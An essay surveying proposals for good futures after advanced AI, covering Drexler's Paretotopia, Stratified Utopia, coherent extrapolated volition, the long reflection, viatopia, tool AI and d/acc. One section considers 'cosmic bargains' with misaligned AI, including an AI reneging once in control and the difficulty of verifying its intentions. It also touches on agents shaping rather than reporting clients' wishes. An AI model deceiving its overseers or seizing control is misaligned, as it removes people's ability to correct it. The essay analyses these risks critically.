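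Even free choices can close off options for others. If the last speakers of a language all move away for better lives, nobody has wronged them, but their grandchildren can't choose to grow up speaking it. A society may also lose out because it spends on its members what rivals spend on growth, which raises the question of whether kind societies can outcompete ruthless ones.

### Growth as a reason not to fight

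Separate societies also have to divide land, energy and eventually space. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that AI could make this easier by greatly increasing the total amount of resources. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018) uses "Paretotopia" for futures that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present. The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who studied changes that make some people better off and nobody worse off.

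Suppose two countries each hold half of the world's resources. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one country ends up with 90 per cent of it, the other loses 70 per cent of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold and is divided the same way, the poorer country still has 200 times as much as before. Drexler says billionaires could build starships while the world's poorest people had only orbital spacecraft.

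The prospect of growth also makes it riskier to try to seize resources. Drexler assumes that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same. Suppose that a country can accept half of the new total or try to seize 90 per cent, and that a failed attempt leaves both countries with what they have today. With 50 per cent growth, the attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above 41 per cent (log 1.5 / log 2.7 = 0.41). With thousandfold growth, the chance has to exceed 92 per cent (log 1,000 / log 1,800 = 0.92). Going from half to 90 per cent adds the same value in both cases, but with thousandfold growth each side has far more to lose if the attempt fails.

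But leaders have to believe in the growth before it arrives. Drexler thought in 2018 that policymakers wouldn't take such forecasts seriously until events changed their minds, so he wanted people to have draft agreements ready by then. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* warns of a last scramble for position in the meantime.

The calculation above leaves out the power that resources bring. A country with 90 per cent of everything might use it to take the other 10 per cent. In a 2024 essay of the same name, Drexler concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem. He believes weaker parties could still have secure defences, but the essay doesn't show how.

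### Letting AI agents negotiate

Many bargains that would benefit everyone never happen because arranging them is too much trouble. A hundred households might each be willing to pay a little to move a noisy delivery-drone route, but nobody wants to spend a month organising them. If each household had an AI agent, the agents could work out how much each household valued quiet, make the company an offer and collect the money in an afternoon. Writers on AI call this Coasean bargaining, after the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that people can reach an efficient outcome by bargaining if doing so takes no effort or money.

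An efficient outcome need not be fair. If the company has a right to fly, the households pay it to move its drones, while if the households have a right to quiet, the company pays them to put up with the noise. The drones might end up on the same route either way, but the initial rights determine who pays. Who owns what at the start therefore matters more when bargaining is easy. Clients also need to know that their agents are reporting their wishes and not shaping them.

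Groups with different moral views could trade too. Forethought considers partial moral agreement combined with trade the most likely route to a near-best future. But a group could also extort others by threatening to create something they find abhorrent, such as minds in pain, unless they pay. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that if groups carry out some of these threats, the future could lose much of its value or even be worse than nothing. It also warns that a majority might ban what a minority values most.

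### Near resources and distant ones

*Stratified Utopia* applies the idea of trade to all of space. It contrasts "mundane" values, such as raising children, seeing friends or praying at a particular shrine, with "exotic" ones, such as creating as much happiness as physics allows. Mundane values can be satisfied with a modest amount of space close to home, while more space always helps satisfy exotic values, and for most of those one galaxy is as good as another. So people with mundane values get Earth and its surroundings, and people with exotic values get the rest.

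The essay sketches ten levels. Level 0, the innermost, is our world without factory farming or extreme poverty, where people still drive to school and have ordinary jobs. Further out, people live for centuries, then have mechanical bodies, then live in simulations. The outermost levels might contain vast numbers of tiny ecstatic minds, or matter arranged for a purpose nobody alive today could understand.

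A simple model with two sides, settlers with mundane values and maximisers, shows how much both could gain. If the settlers' share of all resources is x, they get a value of x/(x + 0.000001), so a millionth of everything gives them half the value they would get from owning it all. The maximisers' value equals their own share, 1 − x. The table gives each side's value as a percentage of what it would get from owning everything.

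| Settlers' share of resources | Value to settlers | Value to maximisers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9999% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 90.9% | 99.999% |
| 0.0001% | 50% | 99.9999% |

If the two sides fought at even odds and the winner took everything, each would get about 50 per cent of what it wants on average, even if the fight destroyed nothing. If the settlers are given a thousandth of the resources instead, both sides can get about 99.9 per cent of what they want. Even if humanity ended up with only 100,000 galaxies, a low figure that the essay takes from Hanson's work on alien civilisations, the settlers would still have a hundred.

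The result depends on how quickly the settlers are satisfied. If the constant in the formula were 0.1 instead of a millionth, the most equal bargain would give each side about 77 per cent. People could also become harder to satisfy. They might tell their AI systems to make as much money as possible, or decide after long reflection that distant galaxies matter to them. *Stratified Utopia* puts the likelihood of its outcome at about 5 per cent, the product of rough probabilities for four conditions (0.75 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.30).

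The essay's "firewalls" between the levels create a less obvious problem. They keep people near Earth from learning about the stranger places further out, so that those people can go on finding meaning in ordinary life. Most of them would be offered a move outwards when they died. But a person can't choose to leave for a place she has never heard of, and Nozick listed this kind of ignorance among the threats to his framework. The scheme could divide resources without the firewalls, and people who wanted a quieter life could ask not to be told about the other places.

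### What no division can settle

The gains mostly disappear if both sides are maximisers with different aims. An equal division gives each side 50 per cent of the resources, which is also what each could expect from an even fight that destroyed nothing. If fighting would destroy a tenth of all resources, each side could expect 45 per cent from it. Peace then leaves each side five percentage points better off, and together these gains equal the tenth that fighting would have destroyed. That is still a good reason for peace, but a much weaker one than the settlers had.

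Trade does even less for positional goods such as rank. *Stratified Utopia* argues that contests over them are wasteful, so rivals have a reason to agree on limits. Two families who each want to be the richest in the city could agree to spend less on outdoing each other, but still only one could be the richest.

Holy sites are even harder to share. In a discussion below the essay, its author accepts that some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, while others would mourn if anyone destroyed the al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. Giving either group an extra galaxy wouldn't console them. The usual proposal for goods that can't be divided is a lottery, which gives each side the same chance as an evenly matched fight. Its only advantage is avoiding the harm of fighting, and it requires the losers to accept the result.

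People can sometimes divide time instead. At the tomb in Hebron that Jews and Muslims both revere as Abraham's, each community has the whole building to itself on ten days a year, and they use separate parts of it the rest of the year. Soldiers guard the arrangement. But taking turns can't help when each side wants a different building on the same ground.

Another group cares about what happens in everyone else's share. A commenter on the essay gives the example of one person who sees wild nature as full of suffering and another who thinks life in a fully AI-managed environment would be torture. Even if they live in different galaxies, each still knows what the other is doing. Someone who believes slavery is wrong still minds when it happens far away. Any plan to divide space, including the one in the scenario "AI 2040: Plan A", therefore needs some rules that apply everywhere, and people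 would have to agree on them.

### Bargains with more powerful AIs

People might also have to bargain with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls such deals "cosmic bargains", in which humanity keeps a limited part of the universe, where people can live well, and its AI successors get the rest.

The table suggests that people could do well with only a little bargaining power. Suppose an AI values resources as the maximisers do and is 99.999 per cent sure of winning a fight. It would do no worse by leaving people 0.001 per cent of the resources than by fighting. If people are as easily satisfied as the settlers, that share gives them about 91 per cent of the value they would get from having everything. But if the AI is certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, it gains nothing by offering even that much.

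People have some leverage over an AI while they still decide whether to release it or keep it running. The AI might also want a reputation for keeping its word if it expects to deal with other powerful agents. But neither reason to keep an agreement necessarily lasts. Once the AI is in control, it can reconsider, and people couldn't punish it for breaking the agreement. They could try to check its intentions before agreeing, but if they could do that reliably, they could probably have built an AI that shared their goals. A bargain would be useful if checking an AI's intentions turned out to be easier than building one that shared people's goals, but nobody has shown that it is.

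Weaker parties have made such agreements before. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868, the United States set aside the Black Hills, which are sacred to the Lakota Sioux, as part of a reservation. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land three years later. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back.

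## Postponing the choice of a final destination

A bargain over galaxies helps only people who know what they want to do with their share. Several writers on AI think nobody knows this well enough yet. They would put off choosing an end state and work to ensure that someone can choose well later. Yudkowsky once proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would choose. MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord would rather humanity took a long time to work it out for itself.

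### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he said without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to all of humanity. A superintelligence would model the minds of everyone alive today and estimate what they would want if four things were true of them.

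- **They knew more.** Fred would ask for box B.
- **They thought faster.** They would find better ways to get what they want, as people often do after another week's thought.
- **They were more the people they wish they were.** Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting others. The AI finds that he really acts from hatred, which he himself believes is never a reason to kill. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the AI doesn't count it among his wishes.
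- **They had grown up further together.** The AI would model how people argue with and influence one another, because nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

The AI would then act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Its first task would be to find out what people would want to replace it with, which might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. Yudkowsky therefore called CEV an "initial dynamic", meaning a starting procedure.

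He hoped that people with opposed values could agree on such a procedure. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, compares these people to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program a figure into an AI, but both might let the AI work out the mass from experiments. It concedes that this is easier to agree on before the AI has produced an answer.

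### Why a veto needs less agreement

Yudkowsky names three ways extrapolation can go wrong. "Spread" means that nobody can predict how a person's wishes would develop. "Muddle" means that the wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now.

Wishes cohere when many people share them strongly, with little uncertainty or confusion about them and little opposition. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.

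How much agreement the AI needs also depends on what it would do. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Steering everyone into one narrow outcome closes off all the others, while ruling one out leaves most of them available. The AI should therefore require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

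The weakness of this rule is that it favours whatever already exists. If abolishing an institution counts as a positive act, a minority could protect slavery. Yudkowsky saw a related problem within two days of writing the essay. People might never agree enough to replace the programmers' first attempt with something much better, because the rules for compromise would themselves be hard to change. He left the asymmetry in the text, but only as something people might adopt later, so his final version of CEV doesn't guarantee it.

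### If the wishes do not agree

Yudkowsky expected more agreement than there is now, because many quarrels rest on factual mistakes or on impulses people would rather not have. He also thought hatreds tend to cancel out, because two hostile peoples want opposite things, while people who wish everyone well, like Gandhi, want roughly the same thing. But two groups that hate each other can still both hate a third.

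Where people disagree, the AI should leave the matter to them. In Arbital's example, the AI would stop a rogue machine from turning everyone into paperclips but wouldn't choose their pizza toppings.

The harder case is one in which people's extrapolated wishes agree on almost nothing. In 2004 Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might have no shared wishes of this kind. The programmers could then try extrapolating further or asking the questions in a different order, and if that failed too, the AI should shut down safely. He would allow them about three attempts in all, because people who try sixteen definitions until they like the result have chosen the result themselves. The later account leaves less room for concluding that the method has failed. Under it, a complete lack of agreement is a sign that the programmers picked a silly definition, which gives them a reason to keep looking for one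 that produces agreement.

### Whose wishes, and who checks the answer

CEV starts from living humans only. The argument is that if people would want on reflection to include animals or the dead, their extrapolated wishes will include them. But the same argument would allow the programmers to extrapolate only their own wishes and trust that the result would include everyone else. Arbital's answer is that living people are the ones who can object now, so they are an obvious group for everybody to agree on.

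A reader's comment on the page disputes this, saying that other people might want to weight individuals by their present influence, or to count everyone who has ever lived. If the aim is to give nobody a reason to fight, equal weights are an odd choice, because they take away most of the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators who could block the project. The comment is right that the fairest weights may not be the ones that best keep the peace.

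Another worry is that most people might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. They might vote to give themselves rights, along with the freedom to create artificial minds and torture them. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" but refused to rule it out with a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

The Arbital account adds a safeguard in which the AI would also extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors, and they would get a single yes-or-no vote on the result for everyone. If they rejected it, the AI would calculate again, leaving out any extrapolated selves who would ignore other people's welfare if they had the power to. A second rejection would shut the system down. The safeguard would help the artificial minds only if the contributors were kinder than average, and it would give the people who built the AI a veto that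 nobody else had.

The programmers would have a good deal of influence even without a veto. Yudkowsky allows that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each of which would look best by its own standard. If so, people's approval of the final definition wouldn't show that the programmers had chosen the right starting one.

It is also unclear how anyone could check the result. Yudkowsky suggests a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But an American from 1800 who was shown the year 2000 might have said no because of interracial marriage, and we may judge our descendants just as poorly. Yet if nobody looks, a programming error could kill everyone. A judge would probably notice a world full of paperclips, but might not be able to tell a subtler error from moral progress.

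### Yudkowsky's later doubts

The Arbital account no longer recommends CEV for the first advanced AI, because the goal is too complicated to get right on the first attempt. It recommends that developers begin with an AI that performs some limited task to remove the immediate danger, and agree in advance to attempt CEV afterwards. Somebody would therefore have to hold a great deal of power in the meantime and be trusted to give it up.

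The page had suggested protecting minorities through Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates for different views negotiate. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note about a flaw that Thomas Cederborg had pointed out. In Bostrom's original version, if the delegates fail to agree, a randomly chosen delegate decides everything.

Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the other 99 per cent all want heaven, the random choice is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to each of them, slightly worse than getting nothing. They would therefore do better to give the 1 per cent every resource in the universe in return for a promise not to create hell.

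A different fallback would avoid this particular disaster, but Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could overlook such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He added that people of present-day intelligence probably shouldn't try, however long they deliberated.

### Simulated citizens' assemblies

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, suggested a more modest approach in *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023). It builds on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study a question, hear from experts and argue until they reach a view. Researchers would record many such discussions and train a language model to imitate them. Developers could then put a question about values to many simulated assemblies, with different mixes of participants, and see what they tended to conclude.

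This is more decentralised than CEV, because many separate groups reach their own conclusions and nobody has to define an ideal version of humanity. It is also easier to check, because researchers could keep the records of a real assembly out of the training data and test whether the simulation reached the same conclusion. For example, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the following year.

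But that test works only for questions that real people have already discussed in this way. A simulation of what today's citizens would think after several weekends of discussion may also preserve errors that they would take a century to notice. The developer would still choose the questions and run the model.

A more radical version would drop collective decisions and let an AI carry out each individual's own extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky rejected this as a starting point because somebody would still have to write the rules for what happens when two people's wishes conflict. A collective process could later hand those decisions to individuals, but individuals acting separately would have no way to rewrite the rules. He also worried that a six-month-old's wishes, extrapolated in isolation, might not include growing into a human adult.

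### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. In the first, existential security, people reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters to a low level and keep it there. In the second, the long reflection, they work out what kind of future would be best. They set about achieving that future only in the third stage, perhaps by settling other galaxies.

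Under CEV, people would receive a prediction of what they would conclude after much more thought. In a long reflection, they would do the thinking themselves and could explain why they had changed their minds. In Ord's view, people could go on curing diseases and raising families without all becoming philosophers, as long as nobody took a drastic step that later generations couldn't undo. MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that it would be worth spending many centuries on this before settling the stars. That delay would be short compared with the billions of years the stars will keep shining.

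The economist Robin Hanson attacked the idea in a 2021 blog post, *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He argued that many small, local choices add up within decades to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. For example, cities grew around the car without any council intending to decide how a continent would live, and rebuilding the suburbs now would cost a fortune. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a very strong world government, which might be reluctant to declare the reflection over.

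Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, make a similar objection from economics. Even at 3 per cent annual growth, the world economy would be more than 360 times its present size after two centuries. They doubt that people could spend 200 years preparing for radical change without first blocking the growth that causes it. Their objection goes a little too far, because the economy has grown enormously since 1800 without anyone settling humanity's final destination. A period of reflection could allow growth and ban only a few specific acts. Hanson's objection is harder to answer, since people may not recognise the irreversible steps until they have taken them.

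One reply, which Forethought suggests in a footnote to the viatopia essay, is that superintelligence could do so much thinking that the reflection might not take long in calendar time. But people can't follow an argument that would take them a million years to read. As Goldstein and Salib point out, people would have to either obey the AI's conclusions or treat those conclusions as one more contribution to public debate. Obedience would bring back most of the problems of CEV. If the AI has to persuade people instead, it may fail, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell good persuasion from manipulation.

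### The paradox of preserving options

A long reflection can begin only once the world is safe, and making it safe may require large, irreversible choices. MacAskill called this the "lock-in paradox" in *What We Owe the Future*, because people may first have to lock in certain institutions to stop anyone from locking in their values. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he used "lock-out" for a binding decision meant to keep other decisions open.

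His example is a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. Whoever arrived first might keep what they found, and later ships might never overtake earlier ones, so a race could decide who owns most of the universe before anyone had thought about how to share it. But the ban would have to be almost perfect, because if one company launched a fleet of fast probes in 2090, it might be impossible to catch them.

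The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is an encouraging precedent. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlapped. The treaty neither recognised nor rejected these claims but forbade new ones while it remained in force, and it has lasted for more than sixty years. However, it has been fairly easy to keep, because hardly anyone could make money by breaking it. The resources in space might be worth far more. Forethought notes that the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth.

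Slowing down AI raises the same problem more acutely. Forethought suggests that a country or coalition well ahead of its rivals would be able to pause at the most dangerous moments, as would a single international project with no rivals. But it also warns that either arrangement might leave one extremely powerful body in charge, making autocracy more likely. A pause meant to keep humanity's options open could then let whoever ran the project choose among them alone.

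In the interview, MacAskill says this is the main worry about an international project. If there has to be a single project, he would prefer a coalition of democracies to the United States alone, because five countries are unlikely to all become authoritarian. If each had a 20 per cent chance of doing so and the chances were independent, the chance of all five doing so would be about 1 in 3,000. The chances wouldn't be independent, though, because every member would have access to the same AI and face the same temptations.

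Wiblin, who conducted the interview, compares MacAskill's aim to a constitutional convention, where people who disagree about the laws they want can still agree on how to make them. MacAskill likes the comparison and points to the American convention of 1787, which established a system that can change. But the delegates made some provisions harder to change than others. They barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. They also provided that no state could lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, and that rule still applies, although California now has more than sixty times as many people as Wyoming. The states that gained from these rules had demanded them as a condition of joining. Countries negotiating over AI or space would probably make similar demands.

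Doing nothing also closes off options, so the paradox doesn't justify inaction, but it does give people a reason to prefer restrictions that later generations can lift and that several independent bodies enforce. Expiry dates help, but an AI could do centuries' worth of thinking in the 20 years before a law lapsed, so Forethought suggests that a law might instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

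### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines this as a society that hasn't reached its final destination, and may not know what that destination is, but is well placed to end up with a near-best future. The name means "by way of this place". MacAskill compares a viatopia to high ground that lost travellers climb to look for a route. Nozick's framework of many communities could be another version of viatopia.

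MacAskill presents this idea as an alternative to two older approaches. A utopian decides what the ideal society is and aims straight for it, for instance by building an AI to maximise happiness and putting it in charge. Someone who follows Popper or Kelly solves the most pressing problems one at a time. He thinks this second approach gives too little help when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once and people have to decide which matters most.

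To describe viatopia without choosing a destination, he borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" are things that would help a society whatever future it was aiming for:

- material abundance;
- scientific knowledge and technology;
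- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition;
- the ability to gain from trade;
- a very low risk of catastrophe.

A society could have all of these and still head in a bad direction, so he adds conditions for steering it. People should keep many futures possible, and should be able and willing to reflect on their values. Better arguments should win out over time, and collective decisions should give people as much as possible of what they value. The arrangement should also be hard to overturn. He describes both lists as provisional.

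In a footnote, MacAskill defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. This is a high standard by his own reckoning, since the figures he used to illustrate survival and flourishing put today's world at about 8 per cent of the best feasible future. Yet a society would meet this standard if it had a 56 per cent chance of a future worth 90 per cent of the best and a 44 per cent chance of a worthless one, because its expected value would be just over 50 per cent. Most people wouldn't describe that society as "on track", and those odds hardly fit with a very low risk of catastrophe.

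Goldstein and Salib object to having a threshold at all. They imagine a small, well-meaning group that could seize power, with a 20 per cent chance of producing a society worth 50 per cent of the best future and an 80 per cent chance of producing one worth nothing. A liberal society would be certain to reach 45 per cent. The coup is worth only 10 per cent on average, but it offers the only chance of a viatopia, so someone who cared solely about reaching the threshold would have to support it. MacAskill surely wouldn't, because his other work ranks futures by their expected value. But then the threshold doesn't affect the decision, and "viatopia" is just a name for societies with high expected value.

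David Mathers, commenting on the Forethought essay, asks why people who have been so bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's best defence is that the means people need vary less than their ends. Monks and libertarian programmers, for example, both need food and peace. This defence is much weaker for the steering conditions. In another comment, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, points out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. A religious conservative and a secular liberal could each design a process in which the better arguments win, and each might think the other's process was rigged. Dai thinks that solving this would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that was convincing enough for nearly everyone to accept.

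### MacAskill's more specific answers

In the essay, MacAskill promises later instalments on what viatopia might look like in practice. In the 80,000 Hours interview a month later, Wiblin asked whether the idea was vacuous, since nobody would object to a society that was likely to reach a good future. MacAskill replied that he meant it as a framework for organising thought. He said a fuller version would have to settle how widely power is spread, whether AI systems or future generations have any of it, when people make the biggest decisions, and whether they make them by voting, through markets or in some other way.

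MacAskill is firmest about spreading power widely. He argues that any single ruler probably has the wrong moral view, that people who reach the top are often ruthless, and that a ruler without equals hears few objections and so has less reason to think again. Some people who worry about extinction would instead like very few actors to control advanced AI, because each additional one might build a dangerous system or a biological weapon.

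This makes viatopia much more specific, and it partly answers another of Mathers's comments, that the essay didn't mention concentrations of wealth or power. It also makes viatopia easier to reject, because someone who thinks that any of fifty laboratories could accidentally cause a catastrophe may consider wide distribution the more dangerous choice. MacAskill calls that position "not an insane view".

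Widely spread power would also let people with different moral views trade with each other, which is where he places most of his hope. Such trade invites blackmail, because paying one person to close a cruel farm gives others a reason to open one, and he still has no settled remedy for this.

### Cures or wisdom

MacAskill himself poses a hard test for viatopia in his essay: should people speed up AI to cure disease and create abundance as soon as possible, or slow down and invest in wisdom, security and cooperation?

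His lists don't settle how fast to go. Abundance and scientific knowledge are reasons to go faster, while a low risk of catastrophe and keeping many futures possible are mostly reasons to slow down. He doesn't say how much of one is worth giving up for another. He is clearer in the interview, where he says that someone who aims for viatopia may put avoiding a permanently bad future above getting the benefits quickly. That answers the question, but someone who had never heard of viatopia could give the same answer. Bostrom's argument that survival is worth millions of years of delay leads to the same ranking, and a follower of Popper could reasonably treat permanent tyranny as the most urgent evil.

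The ranking also leaves open how long to wait. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would result in as many deaths, on average, as a 0.7 percentage point increase in the chance that AI kills everyone now alive (60 million divided by 8.2 billion). So someone who counted only present people should accept a year's delay only if it cut that risk by more than 0.7 points. Someone who also counted future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction. Both need an estimate of how much a delay would reduce the risk, and they can't derive one from the concept of viatopia.

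When MacAskill does discuss timing, he relies on other arguments. He wants to slow or pause AI development once AI systems are doing much of the research that improves AI, because progress will then be at its fastest and most dangerous. By that point AI could also help with safety research, and governments might be more alarmed. A panel of well-known experts, including some sceptics, could announce that AI had reached this point, and countries would then meet to decide how to respond.

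He opposes the pauses on training new models that campaigners have proposed so far. He thinks they would let less careful companies catch up with the leaders while everyone kept stockpiling chips, so progress would jump as soon as anyone broke the agreement. He thinks limiting the supply of chips is more promising, though that might also help companies that are behind. He could be right, but that depends on how companies and governments behave. Someone who shared his aim but expected them to ignore the panel would have good reason to want a pause sooner.

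The people harmed by waiting would mostly not be the people who benefit. A woman of 50 with motor neurone disease might die during the pause so that people born in 2200 could have a better choice of futures. MacAskill accepts that the trade-offs would be "very rough". How rough they would be depends partly on whether AI systems built only for medicine could find her a cure while work on more general systems stopped.

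## A good future without superintelligence

Curing motor neurone disease may not require superintelligence. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that AI tools under human direction could supply almost everything people want from AI. He wants governments to prohibit much stronger systems, at least until people know how to control them. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favours spreading AI's power widely and speeding up technologies that protect people. Both want people to keep understanding their world and making the important decisions.

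### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. An autonomous system acts with little supervision, a general one handles many kinds of tasks, and an intelligent one does its tasks well. He thinks a system with a high level of all three could replace people, while a system that lacks at least one can remain a tool.

| System | What it lacks | Treatment under Aguirre's plan |
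|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Generality | Existing safety rules |
| Personal assistant of modest ability | High intelligence | Ordinary liability |
| Adviser that answers expert questions on any subject but can't act | Autonomy | Ordinary liability |
| Agent that does expert work in any field unsupervised | Nothing | Strict liability, and no licence without strong guarantees of safety and control |

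Aguirre would make developers strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if the victim couldn't show that somebody was at fault, as ordinary liability requires. He would also make executives personally liable, in some cases under criminal law. He hopes companies would then decide not to build full AGI until they could make it safe.

He would add two limits on computing. No model could use more than 10²⁷ operations in total, which was more than any developer had used by early 2025, or run faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. He estimates that OpenAI's o3 needed about that speed to solve abstract puzzles as fast as a person. A more efficient system could do far more within the same limits, so regulators would have to adjust them.

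### What people could do with tools

Aguirre's best example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as OpenAI's general model GPT-4. It is superhuman at this one task and doesn't threaten human control. But AlphaFold learned from a large public collection of protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, and researchers have nothing comparable for most diseases.

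Amodei's account of what slows science down supports Aguirre's case. If a million artificial geniuses would still have to wait for cells to grow, human scientists with excellent tools would probably be behind them, but might not be as far behind as the difference in intelligence suggests. Aguirre admits that people would wait longer for cures and calls this "a real cost".

People with AI tools would also keep more of their bargaining power. Aguirre cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators, in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of jobs but collapse once it takes over too much. If governments stopped AI development before that point, most workers could still earn a living and go on strike. Aguirre still expects many people to lose their jobs, and wants them to receive a basic income or a share in AI companies.

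Developers hope to use each generation of AI to help build the next, ending with a superintelligence that is still obedient. Aguirre compares this to a fern trying to control General Motors. The fern persuades a first-grader to look after it, the child writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive. General Motors will then do what the fern wants only to the extent that its executives and shareholders already care about ferns. The analogy assumes that loyalty fades along the chain, which alignment researchers are trying to prevent. Aguirre's argument about timing doesn't depend on the analogy. He argues for waiting because a superintelligence can still be built later, but building one too soon may be irreversible.

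### Technologies that favour defence

Buterin introduced his approach in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and developed it in *d/acc* (2025), which stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants inventors to concentrate on technologies that are more useful for protecting people than for harming them, and that don't require giving more power to a central authority.

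To protect against disease, he favours air filters, wastewater monitoring and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions. To protect against hackers, he favours formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as intended. Prediction markets make it harder to mislead people, as does Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. Solar panels and batteries can supply a town with electricity when the grid fails.

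Buterin argues that democratic and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy, as in Switzerland. Where attack is easy, he says, people fight until the strongest rules, or someone offers to protect everybody and then stays in charge permanently. Most of his examples of defensive technology, such as air filters, protect households more than governments, so they would do little to help a society imprison its members.

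He illustrates this with a pandemic in 2042. Someone with an immune condition updates a pocket air tester to detect the new virus, and an AI assistant running on their own device recommends only restaurants with clean air. Most people just put on a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. About 60 per cent follow these rules, and the virus is gone in two months. The arithmetic is plausible, because if those 60 per cent infect nobody, the outbreak shrinks as long as each infected person would otherwise infect fewer than 2.5 others (2.5 × 0.4 = 1), and air filters would already have reduced that number.

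Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, is less sure that defence can keep up. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he worries about "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that a small group could follow cheaply to cause a catastrophe. There may be no defence against some of them, and people could then protect themselves only by suppressing the research that leads to them. That would probably take the kind of central authority Buterin wants to avoid. Nielsen also argues that how much power a superintelligence confers matters more than who controls it, since an obedient one could do terrible damage for a doomsday cult. If he is right, spreading such power widely would make things worse.

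Buterin wants to avoid superintelligence only temporarily. He would start with AI tools, connect them ever more closely to people through devices such as brain-computer interfaces, and end with a superintelligence that is part machine and part human. Nielsen warns that these interfaces could also create new opportunities for misuse.

### Two scenarios for 2035

Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* turns these ideas into two scenarios, one for tool AI and one for d/acc. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, who runs the institute's Existential Hope programme, wrote them in 2025, interviewing experts and revising the drafts through several rounds of feedback. Thirteen people contributed to each, including Aguirre for tool AI and Buterin for d/acc, so much of the advice came from people who already liked the idea. Both scenarios run to 2035, and Foresight Institute describes them as "not predictions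 or endorsements".

In the tool AI scenario, AI systems speed up progress but leave judgement to people. National and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to every citizen. The dividends give people an income from automation even if their wages fall, though some poverty remains.

The d/acc scenario describes local life in more detail. Communities earn money from solar panels and batteries, which also supply power when the grid goes down. Container farms and seed co-operatives supplement large-scale agriculture, and scientists divide their careers between universities, companies, open-source projects and prediction markets. Rich communities can afford several days of backup power, while poor ones remain vulnerable to every grid failure.

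A commenter on Foresight Institute's launch post doubted several of these details, saying that batteries that last for days are still prohibitively expensive, farming under artificial light is inefficient, and most scientists would rather specialise. Petrini and Erkers could change these details without giving up the scenario.

The same commenter raised a doubt about tool AI that is harder to answer. The scenario report says that nearly every expert interviewed preferred a tool AI future, at least in the near term, but only one of the 39 Effective Altruism Forum users the commenter surveyed voted to ban AI agents. Erkers replied that the experts mostly saw tool AI as an interim solution that would let people build AGI later, when they were better prepared. On that reading, tool AI is closer to MacAskill's viatopia than to an end state.

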